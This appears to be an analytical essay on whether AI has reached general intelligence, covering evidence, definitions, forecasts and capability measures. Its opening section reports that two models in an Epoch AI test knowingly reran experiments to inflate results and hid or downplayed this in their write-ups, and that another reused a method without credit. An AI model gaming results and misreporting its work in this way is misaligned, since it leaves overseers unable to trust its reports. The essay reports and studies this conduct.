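AI research is also among the things developers most want their models to do. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether models could invent a method for training AI as good as one that people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had been trained on the SDPO paper, and cut them off from the internet. Each model got a good existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one specialised chip for about four months. It had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

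On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar running times and counted only improvements the rules allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both reported better results than they had achieved. They reran almost identical experiments, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above its true average. The transcripts showed that both models had recognised this problem and reran the experiments anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to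 score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

Some newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original. So the difficulty lay both in having the idea and in carrying it out.

The contrast with mathematics may arise partly because experimental results are harder to check than proofs. The proof checker Lean rejects a proof with a gap within minutes or hours, and the model can try again. A lucky result looks the same as a real improvement until somebody repeats the experiment. A model that succeeds 6% of the time is very useful when a computer can discard its failures, but much less useful when people have to investigate every claim. This explanation is uncertain because Epoch AI's main test used different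 models from OpenAI's mathematics release, and training a network also involves practical work that a proof does not.

The test also set a demanding standard, because SDPO is a published success and most researchers who set out to beat a good method with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail to match it. So the results don't establish that Sol and Fable 5 are worse at this work than a typical researcher. But they count against claims that models of that generation could reliably do such research by themselves, and they show why a model's own report of success is weak evidence.

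### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

Most claims that AI has reached human level rely on evidence from many fields. In a February 2026 Comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argue that current LLMs already have general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they define general intelligence as breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas rather than superficial engagement.

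Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People are clear cases of general intelligence, so it can't require anything that ordinary people lack.
2. We infer that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines in the same way.
4. LLMs show more breadth and depth than we demand of any individual person.
5. So we should conclude that LLMs are generally intelligent.

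This is an inference to the best explanation. When somebody discusses history, fixes a bicycle and solves a new puzzle, general intelligence explains all three successes better than three separate tricks would. On this view, general intelligence also best explains an LLM's varied successes. The Comment groups the evidence into three tiers.

| Tier | What it demands | Did LLMs meet it by February 2026? |
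|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, but few people meet it either |

For the lowest tier, Johnson mentions an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. A perfect imitation would be judged human only as often as real people are, so the judges must have been responding partly to something other than humanness. The experiment is good evidence that the model could hold a convincing conversation, but not that it thought better than the people. The evidence for the highest tier has grown since February, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good candidate for a breakthrough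 of that kind, at least in mathematics.

Much of the Comment is about what general intelligence does not require. The authors say it does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. They also say that an intelligent system need not work like a human brain, exceed human ability or have a body. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. They say a system can be intelligent without goals of its own, and compare such a system to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked. They don't think false statements disqualify LLMs, since people also have false memories and assert them confidently.

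### Objections and replies

In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the idea that behaviour can be enough to establish intelligence. He points out that a large enough look-up table could give a sensible reply to any typed message, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. This shows that intelligent behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but a look-up table can't plausibly explain how LLMs work. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 tokens. A model with a trillion parameters can't store a reply to each one, so it must use methods that cover many messages at once. A more plausible alternative to general intelligence is that these methods are a collection of shortcuts.

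Maudlin's other, stronger objection is that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including what we know about the thing that produced the behaviour. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper learned that many people had been making realistic fake fruit. Maudlin thinks the same is true of LLMs, because engineers built them and they did not grow up or go to school. For a similar reason, a bar exam result supports less about a model than about a graduate. The objection is a good reply to the idea that only bias could make anyone treat the two cases differently.

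The inference may still hold for a machine. The shopper can cut the apple open or plant its seeds, and researchers can test a model in new ways or trace its methods. An open problem is an especially useful test because a model without mathematical ability could hardly solve it from memory. Maudlin holds that output alone could never be enough. Researchers usually have more than the output, but not yet enough to settle the matter. In Johnson's account, Bergen acknowledges that researchers can't explain why their attempts to build such capable systems succeeded. That makes it equally hard to show that LLMs do something similar to human thinking or that they don't. Vannacci, by contrast, assumed in replying to the Comment that we do know how LLMs work.

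Developers also train LLMs to produce the behaviour that people treat as a sign of intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to build and judge a system with the same tests. On this view, a model that passes the bar exam behaves "as if" it knows the law, and we shouldn't infer anything more. The objection is strong when people judge an answer by how it sounds, since training can improve the sound without improving the substance. It is weaker when the answer can be checked independently. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes, because the program either runs or doesn't. A proof can also be checked, and if it solves a problem that nobody had solved before, developers could not have trained the model on the correct answer.

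Other critics say the Comment leaves out something essential. Will Conner, also writing on Daily Nous, suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. He complains that comparing LLMs with an oracle merely asserts that a system doesn't need this ability. The models in Epoch AI's research test pursued a goal for a long time and changed their plans as they worked, but people had set the goal. Whether that is enough depends on why forming goals matters. If it matters because it helps a system solve problems, researchers can measure how much it helps. But if it is part of what "general intelligence" means, a system that can't do it isn't generally intelligent, however many problems it solves.

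On the same blog, Daniel Story pointed out an inconsistency in the Comment. It begins with a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. It later calls demanding a body an "anthropocentric bias", although some of those tasks, such as controlling one's movements, involve a body. The authors could reply that movement isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows for exceptions. Either reply may be reasonable, but the conclusion would then depend on which human tasks they leave out.

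The dispute over learning also depends on what people want "intelligence" to cover. Elisa Freschi, another contributor, objects that a child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the data an LLM needs. The Comment replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of playing chess, but if both masters had to learn a new game by next month, we would bet on the faster learner. Slow learning is therefore a serious objection to claims about how well a system will cope with something new, though not to claims about what it can do now.

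### The announcements of September 2026

The debate became more public when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release as the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

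Huang and Brockman both had a financial interest in the claim. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang's declaration was his second of the year. They could still be right, and Brockman had unusually good access to the model. But without a definition of AGI, nobody else can check the claim or say what evidence would show it to be false.

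The AGI Society, a research organisation, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. It concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It also found a problem with which system the claim concerns. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had translated it into formal language and verified it. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence of what OpenAI can build than of what Astra can do.

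### Four definitions applied to the same generation of systems

Some people think AGI arrived years before Astra. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although they could barely write. He argues that language makes every other ability possible because an LLM has no clean separation between language and reasoning. Experiments by Han and colleagues are evidence against this lack of separation, since disrupting language neurons left most reasoning intact. But the experiments don't affect the claim that the early models were general, which depends only on how many kinds of task they could attempt.

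Most definitions of AGI also require a certain level of ability, but they differ in what they measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts prominent definitions into families and applies them to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the performance definition, though newer evidence changes some of the details.

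| Definition | What it measures | Recent evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Success at tasks in many fields | Astra scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems and 57.2% on expert questions from many subjects | Yes, if the standard is one ordinary person |
| Economic | Ability to replace human workers | Six models tried real tasks from one organisation's work and could not take it over | Not yet |
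| Skill acquisition | Efficiency in learning new tasks | Astra needed fewer actions than a typical person on 96% of levels in unfamiliar games | Yes within a game, no if training counts |
| Human test battery | The range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult | Models from 2025 were very poor at storing long-term memories | No for those models, unsettled for Astra |

Even under the performance definition, people can disagree about whether AI has reached human level. Aguilera Briones notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves out which humans, which tasks, and how much time and help each side gets. A score of 57.2% on the expert questions would be extraordinary for one person, because nobody is an expert in so many subjects, but poor for a group with one expert in each subject.

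Judging whether AI meets the economic definition requires evidence about work. One demanding version requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but a job involves more than a list of separate tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles. Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate the organisation. The sample is small and comes from one unusual employer, but a system that can do every task should be able to do those 11.

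François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so a high score on familiar tasks is weak evidence of it. In 2025 the best competition entry solved only 24% of a private set of these puzzles, which people find easy. Astra's near-perfect score on the later ARC-AGI-3 games, achieved with a harness that kept its reasoning, is much better evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. However, the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test, warns that mastering it would not prove AGI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July, before Astra's release, that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

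Whether Astra learns efficiently depends on whether we count its training. From the beginning of a game, it used fewer actions than the median person on almost every level, but in training it had read vastly more than any person could. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet. An anonymous contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* compares an LLM's success to firing a projectile from a cannon and claiming to have achieved the flight of a bird. But a person also begins a game with years of experience and a brain that evolution shaped over millions of years. To compare the two fairly, we would have to decide how much of that counts as preparation, and there is no agreed way to do so.

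Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) proposed the human test battery. It uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from correlations among test scores. They found that AI systems had a "jagged" profile, strong where knowledge matters and very weak in some basic abilities, especially storing long-term memories. The battery is a useful list of human abilities, but, as with g, the correlations behind it may not hold in machines.

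A jagged profile also makes the verdict depend on how we combine the scores. Suppose a test measures ten abilities, with 100 as the score of a well-educated adult, and a model scores 100 on nine and 0 on memory. The model passes if it needs an average of at least 80, because its average is 90, but it fails if it needs at least 80 on every ability. David Duffy, another Daily Nous contributor, compares LLMs to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that severely damages memory. We don't usually say such people lack general intelligence, but they would do poorly in many jobs, so the missing ability matters more to an economic definition than to an everyday judgement about a person.

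### Disputes that remain after a definition is fixed

Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence may not settle which definition to use, because calling something intelligent partly expresses what the speaker values. The choice also has practical effects, since the word "AGI" can influence investment and regulation, and a company may prefer the definition that suits its plans. But much of the disagreement about AI would remain even if everyone used the same definition.

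People would still have to agree on what counts as the system being tested. Astra scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, and results on a long-term memory test might differ as much if one harness saved the model's notes and another did not. Another contributor to Leiter Reports asks whether "an LLM" is a single thing or only a convenient name for many separate computations. For most purposes we don't need to settle that question, because other people can test a claim if it specifies the model, the harness and the computing budget.

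They would also have to decide whether the test represents the real task. According to one participant in the same discussion, legal scholars have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. The proposed reason is that the models learn from published judgments, while judges also act on reasons they never write down. Two people who agree that AGI must be able to do a judge's work could therefore disagree about whether a model that excels at written cases can do it. Better evidence could settle their disagreement. For example, experienced judges could compare the model's decisions with those of their colleagues in cases the model had never seen.

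A definition with a clear threshold can still leave open how far a system's ability extends. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. People could agree that a system had met this standard but disagree about whether it could complete a task outside the list. The answer would depend on what had enabled it to complete the eight.

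## Forecasts made without an agreed theory of intelligence

A forecast about AGI goes further than a claim about a present system, beyond both the tasks people have tested and the models anyone has built. Some people conclude from the lack of an agreed theory of intelligence that AGI must be far off, because engineers cannot soon build what they do not understand. Others have predicted dates for its arrival anyway, and by November 2026 some of those dates were barely a year away.

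### Four fallacies and a comparison with alchemy

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute uses the history of failed forecasts to make the case for doubt. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Several car companies promised self-driving cars for 2020. Predictions like these attracted funding, and when they failed, funding fell in slumps known as AI winters. Mitchell blames this cycle partly on how little anyone understands about intelligence, which allows four mistaken assumptions.

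Some forecasts assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. People said this of the chess computer Deep Blue. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

Another mistaken assumption is that whatever people find easy will be easy for machines. Perception and movement feel effortless because they evolved over a very long time, while mathematics feels hard because it is recent. This criticism has held up well. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same year that six models failed to take over ordinary office work at Epoch AI.

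Mitchell takes a third fallacy from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then believed the names were accurate. He suggested calling such a part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Mitchell makes the same criticism of benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension".

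The last fallacy is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain, so that machines will match people once their hardware matches the brain's. Mitchell cites evidence that human thought depends on the body and the emotions. Nobody has shown which tasks a machine must fail if it lacks both, so it is harder to show that someone has committed this fallacy than any of the other three.

Mitchell ends by comparing AI with alchemy, as the computer scientist Terry Winograd had done in 1977, because researchers in both fields try combinations and see what happens, without a satisfactory theory. People often conclude more from this comparison than it supports. Alchemists could not say when they would make gold, but they did make acids and alloys that nobody could yet explain. Mitchell's paper is good evidence that experts have been overconfident about dates for AI progress, but it does not establish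 that a working system has to wait for a theory of intelligence.

By 2026 Mitchell's emphasis had changed. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June essay in The Yale Review, she accepts that AI has helped people to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. But she argues that its abilities are "jagged", meaning that success at one problem is a poor guide to success at a similar one. She also argues that forecasts go wrong because they rely on benchmarks, which predict real-world success badly, and because they treat a job as a collection of separate tasks. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell objects here to inferring from a test result that a machine can do a job, and her objection would hold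 even if machines read scans perfectly.

### Building by search

Building something doesn't require understanding it. Evolution produced human brains by keeping the genes that helped their carriers reproduce, with no understanding involved. People can run this kind of search too. Farmers bred better maize for thousands of years before anyone had heard of a gene, because they only needed to recognise a good plant. Training a language model is roughly this kind of search.

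Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop the race to build AI more capable than people. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people can come to understand intelligence because it shows regularities. Human brains evolved while our ancestors were chipping handaxes, yet people later invented nuclear reactors without evolving a new brain area for them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an ancient philosopher watching a log burn could not have predicted where each ember would fly, but would have been wrong to conclude that nobody would ever know what fire is. They say AI has nonetheless advanced without this understanding, through "growing" AIs after attempts to understand intelligence had stalled. They add that a machine nobody could ever understand might still be dangerous.

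The handaxe argument is weaker evidence for general principles than it looks, because one brain might do many things by combining many separate processes in different ways, as in Thomson's model of test scores. But the reply about growing AIs doesn't depend on general principles, since it requires only that the search works.

How long the search will take is a separate question. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and selected among whole animals that had to survive in the world. Training is far faster, but it selects only for what developers can score, mainly predictions of the next token and answers that a person or program can check. A theory of intelligence would have to show whether this training also produces abilities that developers can't score.

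### Extending a line

Without an agreed theory of intelligence, forecasters extrapolate from a quantity that has been rising steadily. One such quantity is a model's time horizon, measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically. The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for newer models to progress from one-hour tasks to longer ones.

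| Target | Doublings needed | At 135 days each | At 210 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 5.3 | 2.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 11.0 | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 14.3 | 5.3 years | 8.2 years |

More data can narrow the gap between the last two columns, but choosing a row requires deciding how long a task a machine must manage before it can replace an engineer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied on time horizons until the summer of 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then called the method's weaknesses "huge". They did not know which horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. They also reported strong disagreement about whether the doublings should speed up. They began to use two other trends as well,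 revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers.

### The November 2026 forecast for 2027

The same group had become known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario describing month by month how AI might come to automate its own development and then surpass people. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, although their median dates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Their preliminary figure in July was 75%.

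In November the group moved its forecast dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

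Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR on research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They then tried several ways of projecting the new figures forward.

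| What they extended | When it reaches a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Share of research tasks at Anthropic that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Their earlier model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree quite well, but the methods are not independent. Several of them use figures from the same company over the same few months, so an error in METR's estimate would shift more than one of the dates. A speed-up of 1.3 would lead to very different dates from a speed-up of 3. Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative,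 and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even a perfect measurement of the present speed-up would not be enough to support the forecast, which also assumes that every ability AI research still needs will keep improving at the recent rate. Epoch AI's October test, in which neither model matched the human training method, is a reason to doubt this. The wider forecast, about virtually all tasks, also assumes that a system that excels at AI research could soon acquire the expertise of people in every other field. We might expect this of a brilliant human researcher, up to a point, but to expect it of a machine we would need a theory of which abilities depend on which others.

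Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. Readers can't rerun a personal estimate as they could a model, so they have to judge it largely by his experience and record. Mitchell's paper quotes his 2008 prediction that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s as an example of optimism. That prediction looks much better now than Simon's did after the same number of years, and people who count present systems as AGI would say it came true. But it is one forecast, from one of the few forecasters whose early dates we still remember, and whether it succeeded depends on how AGI is defined. To support Legg's odds for 2028, we would need a theory that explains which abilities today's models still lack and predicts whether more of the same kind of training will produce them.

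Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only the science of 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity. The test would at least identify one of the missing abilities in advance.

### Whether more intelligence keeps buying progress

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the political scientist Gautam Mukunda (2026) accepts that AI has transformed some fields but doubts that it will transform the rest as quickly. Mukunda observes that coding, mathematics and weather forecasting all offer plenty of data, fast feedback and clear right answers, whereas curing cancer requires experiments on living things that take years to respond. Intelligence can help researchers choose better experiments, but it can't make them shorter.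 People apply intelligence first where it helps most, so it helps less with the problems that remain. Mukunda cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

An 18-fold rise over about fifty years is roughly 6% a year. A company that could double its number of automated researchers every year would easily exceed that rate, if each new one contributed as much as a person. So harder problems alone don't guarantee a slowdown. Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on thinking and programming and 20 on waiting for experiments. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. Even with infinitely fast AI, it would still take 20 days, so the speed-up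 can't exceed a factor of 5.

This is a stronger objection to predictions about medicine than to the AI Futures Project's forecast, because much of AI research is coding, which is on Mukunda's list of favourable fields. However, training runs take time and chips. Mukunda also reports that a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, includes diminishing returns and still gives about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one.

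Both sides have to make assumptions about how much progress each increase in intelligence brings and how far better thinking can replace experiments. Mukunda credits the question to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the optimists, who asked it in 2024. Bloom's figures provide an answer for chips made by human researchers, but people are mostly guessing about machine researchers in other fields.

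### Perplexity as a yardstick

A rule that limits AI needs a scale for measuring models even more than a forecast does. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the token that comes next a probability p of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If p is always 1/2, the perplexity is 2, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, the average of −log p that training reduces, and the two rank models in the same order.

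On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, which companies could loosen as safeguards improved. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be. They could hardly have derived that limit from perplexity, because a perplexity score by itself does not show how a model compares with a person at law or chemistry, whereas an IQ score does place a person among other people.

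Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of what they know about solving scientific problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. The index in the last column is a general measure of capability, on which higher is better.

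| Model | Loss in pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among companies never to let the loss fall below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan worries that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Companies could also change the loss by altering the training mix or the evaluation format, without making the model any less capable.

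Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same perplexity score in OpenAI's own figures, although nearly three years separate them. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful for following one company's models over time, but not for comparing companies, since they divide text into tokens differently. Patel (2026) writes that loss follows computing power very regularly but is only weakly tied to the abilities people care about. Forecasters can therefore predict a model's loss far better than they can predict the abilities that will come with it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's chart.

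Kaplan's comparison relies on the index being a better guide than the loss, but the index has problems too. Epoch AI publishes a well-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Its leading score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. This would be a clear acceleration if every point represented the same amount of capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

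Any extrapolation from test scores depends on how much ability each point represents. If the best models of four successive years score 100, 110, 120 and 130, progress looks steady. Someone who thinks each ten points represents a doubling of ability could relabel the same models 1, 2, 4 and 8, and progress would appear to accelerate. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and no experiment on the models alone shows which has the right spacing. To choose between them, we would need to know what quantity the scores are supposed to measure.

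One option is to measure the specific things a limit is meant to prevent. Kaplan suggests combining several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. These measures don't require a theory of intelligence, but they can be hard to obtain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

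### Whether ignorance delays a forecast or widens it

Sceptics often treat the missing theory as a reason to expect AGI later, but whether it is one depends on what is unknown. A forecaster might expect a milestone in six years at the present pace of progress, but see a 25% chance that the pace will double and a 25% chance that it will halve, which would bring the milestone in three years or in twelve. If the forecaster then allows a 20% chance that present methods lack an essential idea that will take at least twenty years to find, this added possibility can only make the forecast later.

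| Forecast | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years | 20 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the pace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsure of the pace | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Unsure of the pace, with a possible missing idea | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

Uncertainty about the pace makes both earlier and later arrival more likely. It raises the chance of reaching the milestone within three years from zero to 25%, and it raises the average from 6 years to 6.75 because the late dates move further than the early ones. A missing idea could only delay the milestone. Even so, the forecaster in the last row must assign a higher probability to arrival within three years than the confident forecaster in the first row.

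A sceptic who says that gaps in our understanding of intelligence can only delay AI would have to know that nearly all the unknowns are obstacles. In large projects they often are, and the failed predictions that Mitchell collects seem to suggest the same of AI, but that record is biased. Until a milestone is reached, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. In the 2016 and 2018 surveys that Mitchell cites, the median AI researcher gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2060. Those forecasts may turn out to be decades too late, but nobody can count them as errors until human-level AI arrives.

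Forecasts of intermediate steps avoid most of this bias because they can be checked soon, and events can happen earlier or later than predicted. The AI Futures Project has made errors in both directions. Progress in 2025 was slower than its scenario projected, but by November 2026 progress was faster than its August 2026 model projected. Two misses by one group are a small sample, but they are more consistent with forecast ranges that are too narrow than with forecasts that are always too early.

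## Whether those who deny AI capability must meet the same standard

The gaps in our understanding of intelligence make it hard to deny that a machine is intelligent, as well as to claim that it is. Sceptics who see these gaps as a reason to expect AGI later often see them as a reason to doubt present systems too, arguing that nobody can say a machine has intelligence without knowing what intelligence is.

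1. Both ability claims and limit claims go beyond the cases that people have tested.
2. Going beyond those cases requires some knowledge of what the ability depends on.
3. The knowledge required is the same whether the claim is that a system has the ability or that it lacks it.
4. So if we understand intelligence too poorly to say that a system has it, we also understand it too poorly to say that the system lacks it.

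This symmetry argument applies only to people who assert something. Suppose one person thinks it 95% likely that a model has some ability, another thinks it 50% likely and another 5%. The person at 50% is withholding belief and only has to point out that the evidence is inconclusive. The person at 5% is as confident that the model lacks the ability as the person at 95% is that it has it. Starting from even odds, either of them would need evidence that is 19 times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong.

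People can easily slip from withholding belief to denial. "There is no evidence that the model can reason" may mean that nobody has run a good test, or that the model did badly on good tests. Doctors distinguish a drug that nobody has studied from one that did nothing for 10,000 patients. Withholding belief can also be a mistake when there is a lot of evidence, as there is at the end of 2026 that AI can contribute to research mathematics.

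The assumption that a system lacks an ability is only a starting probability, and evidence can change it. A sceptic might defend this assumption as the natural default because we don't need to test a stone to deny that it can reason, but that is because we already know a great deal about stones. Similarly, we need little evidence to deny that a computer program picked at random can translate French, because it almost certainly can't. Once a program has translated ten pages of French, we can no longer treat it as a program picked at random.

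### How the form of a claim sets its burden

One good demonstration is enough to show that a system can do a task, but a claim that it cannot covers every prompt, tool and budget. A claim that AI will never do the task also covers systems nobody has built.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | One success that luck and leaked answers don't explain | A reason why every attempt would fail |
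| The model usually does this task | A high success rate in a fair sample | A low success rate in a fair sample |
| The model can do every task of this kind | Success on varied tasks, and a reason to expect it on the rest | One failure that auxiliary factors don't explain |
| The model cannot do this task | A reason why every prompt, tool and budget would fail | One genuine success |
| No AI system will ever do this task | A reason that also covers future systems | One genuine success by any system |

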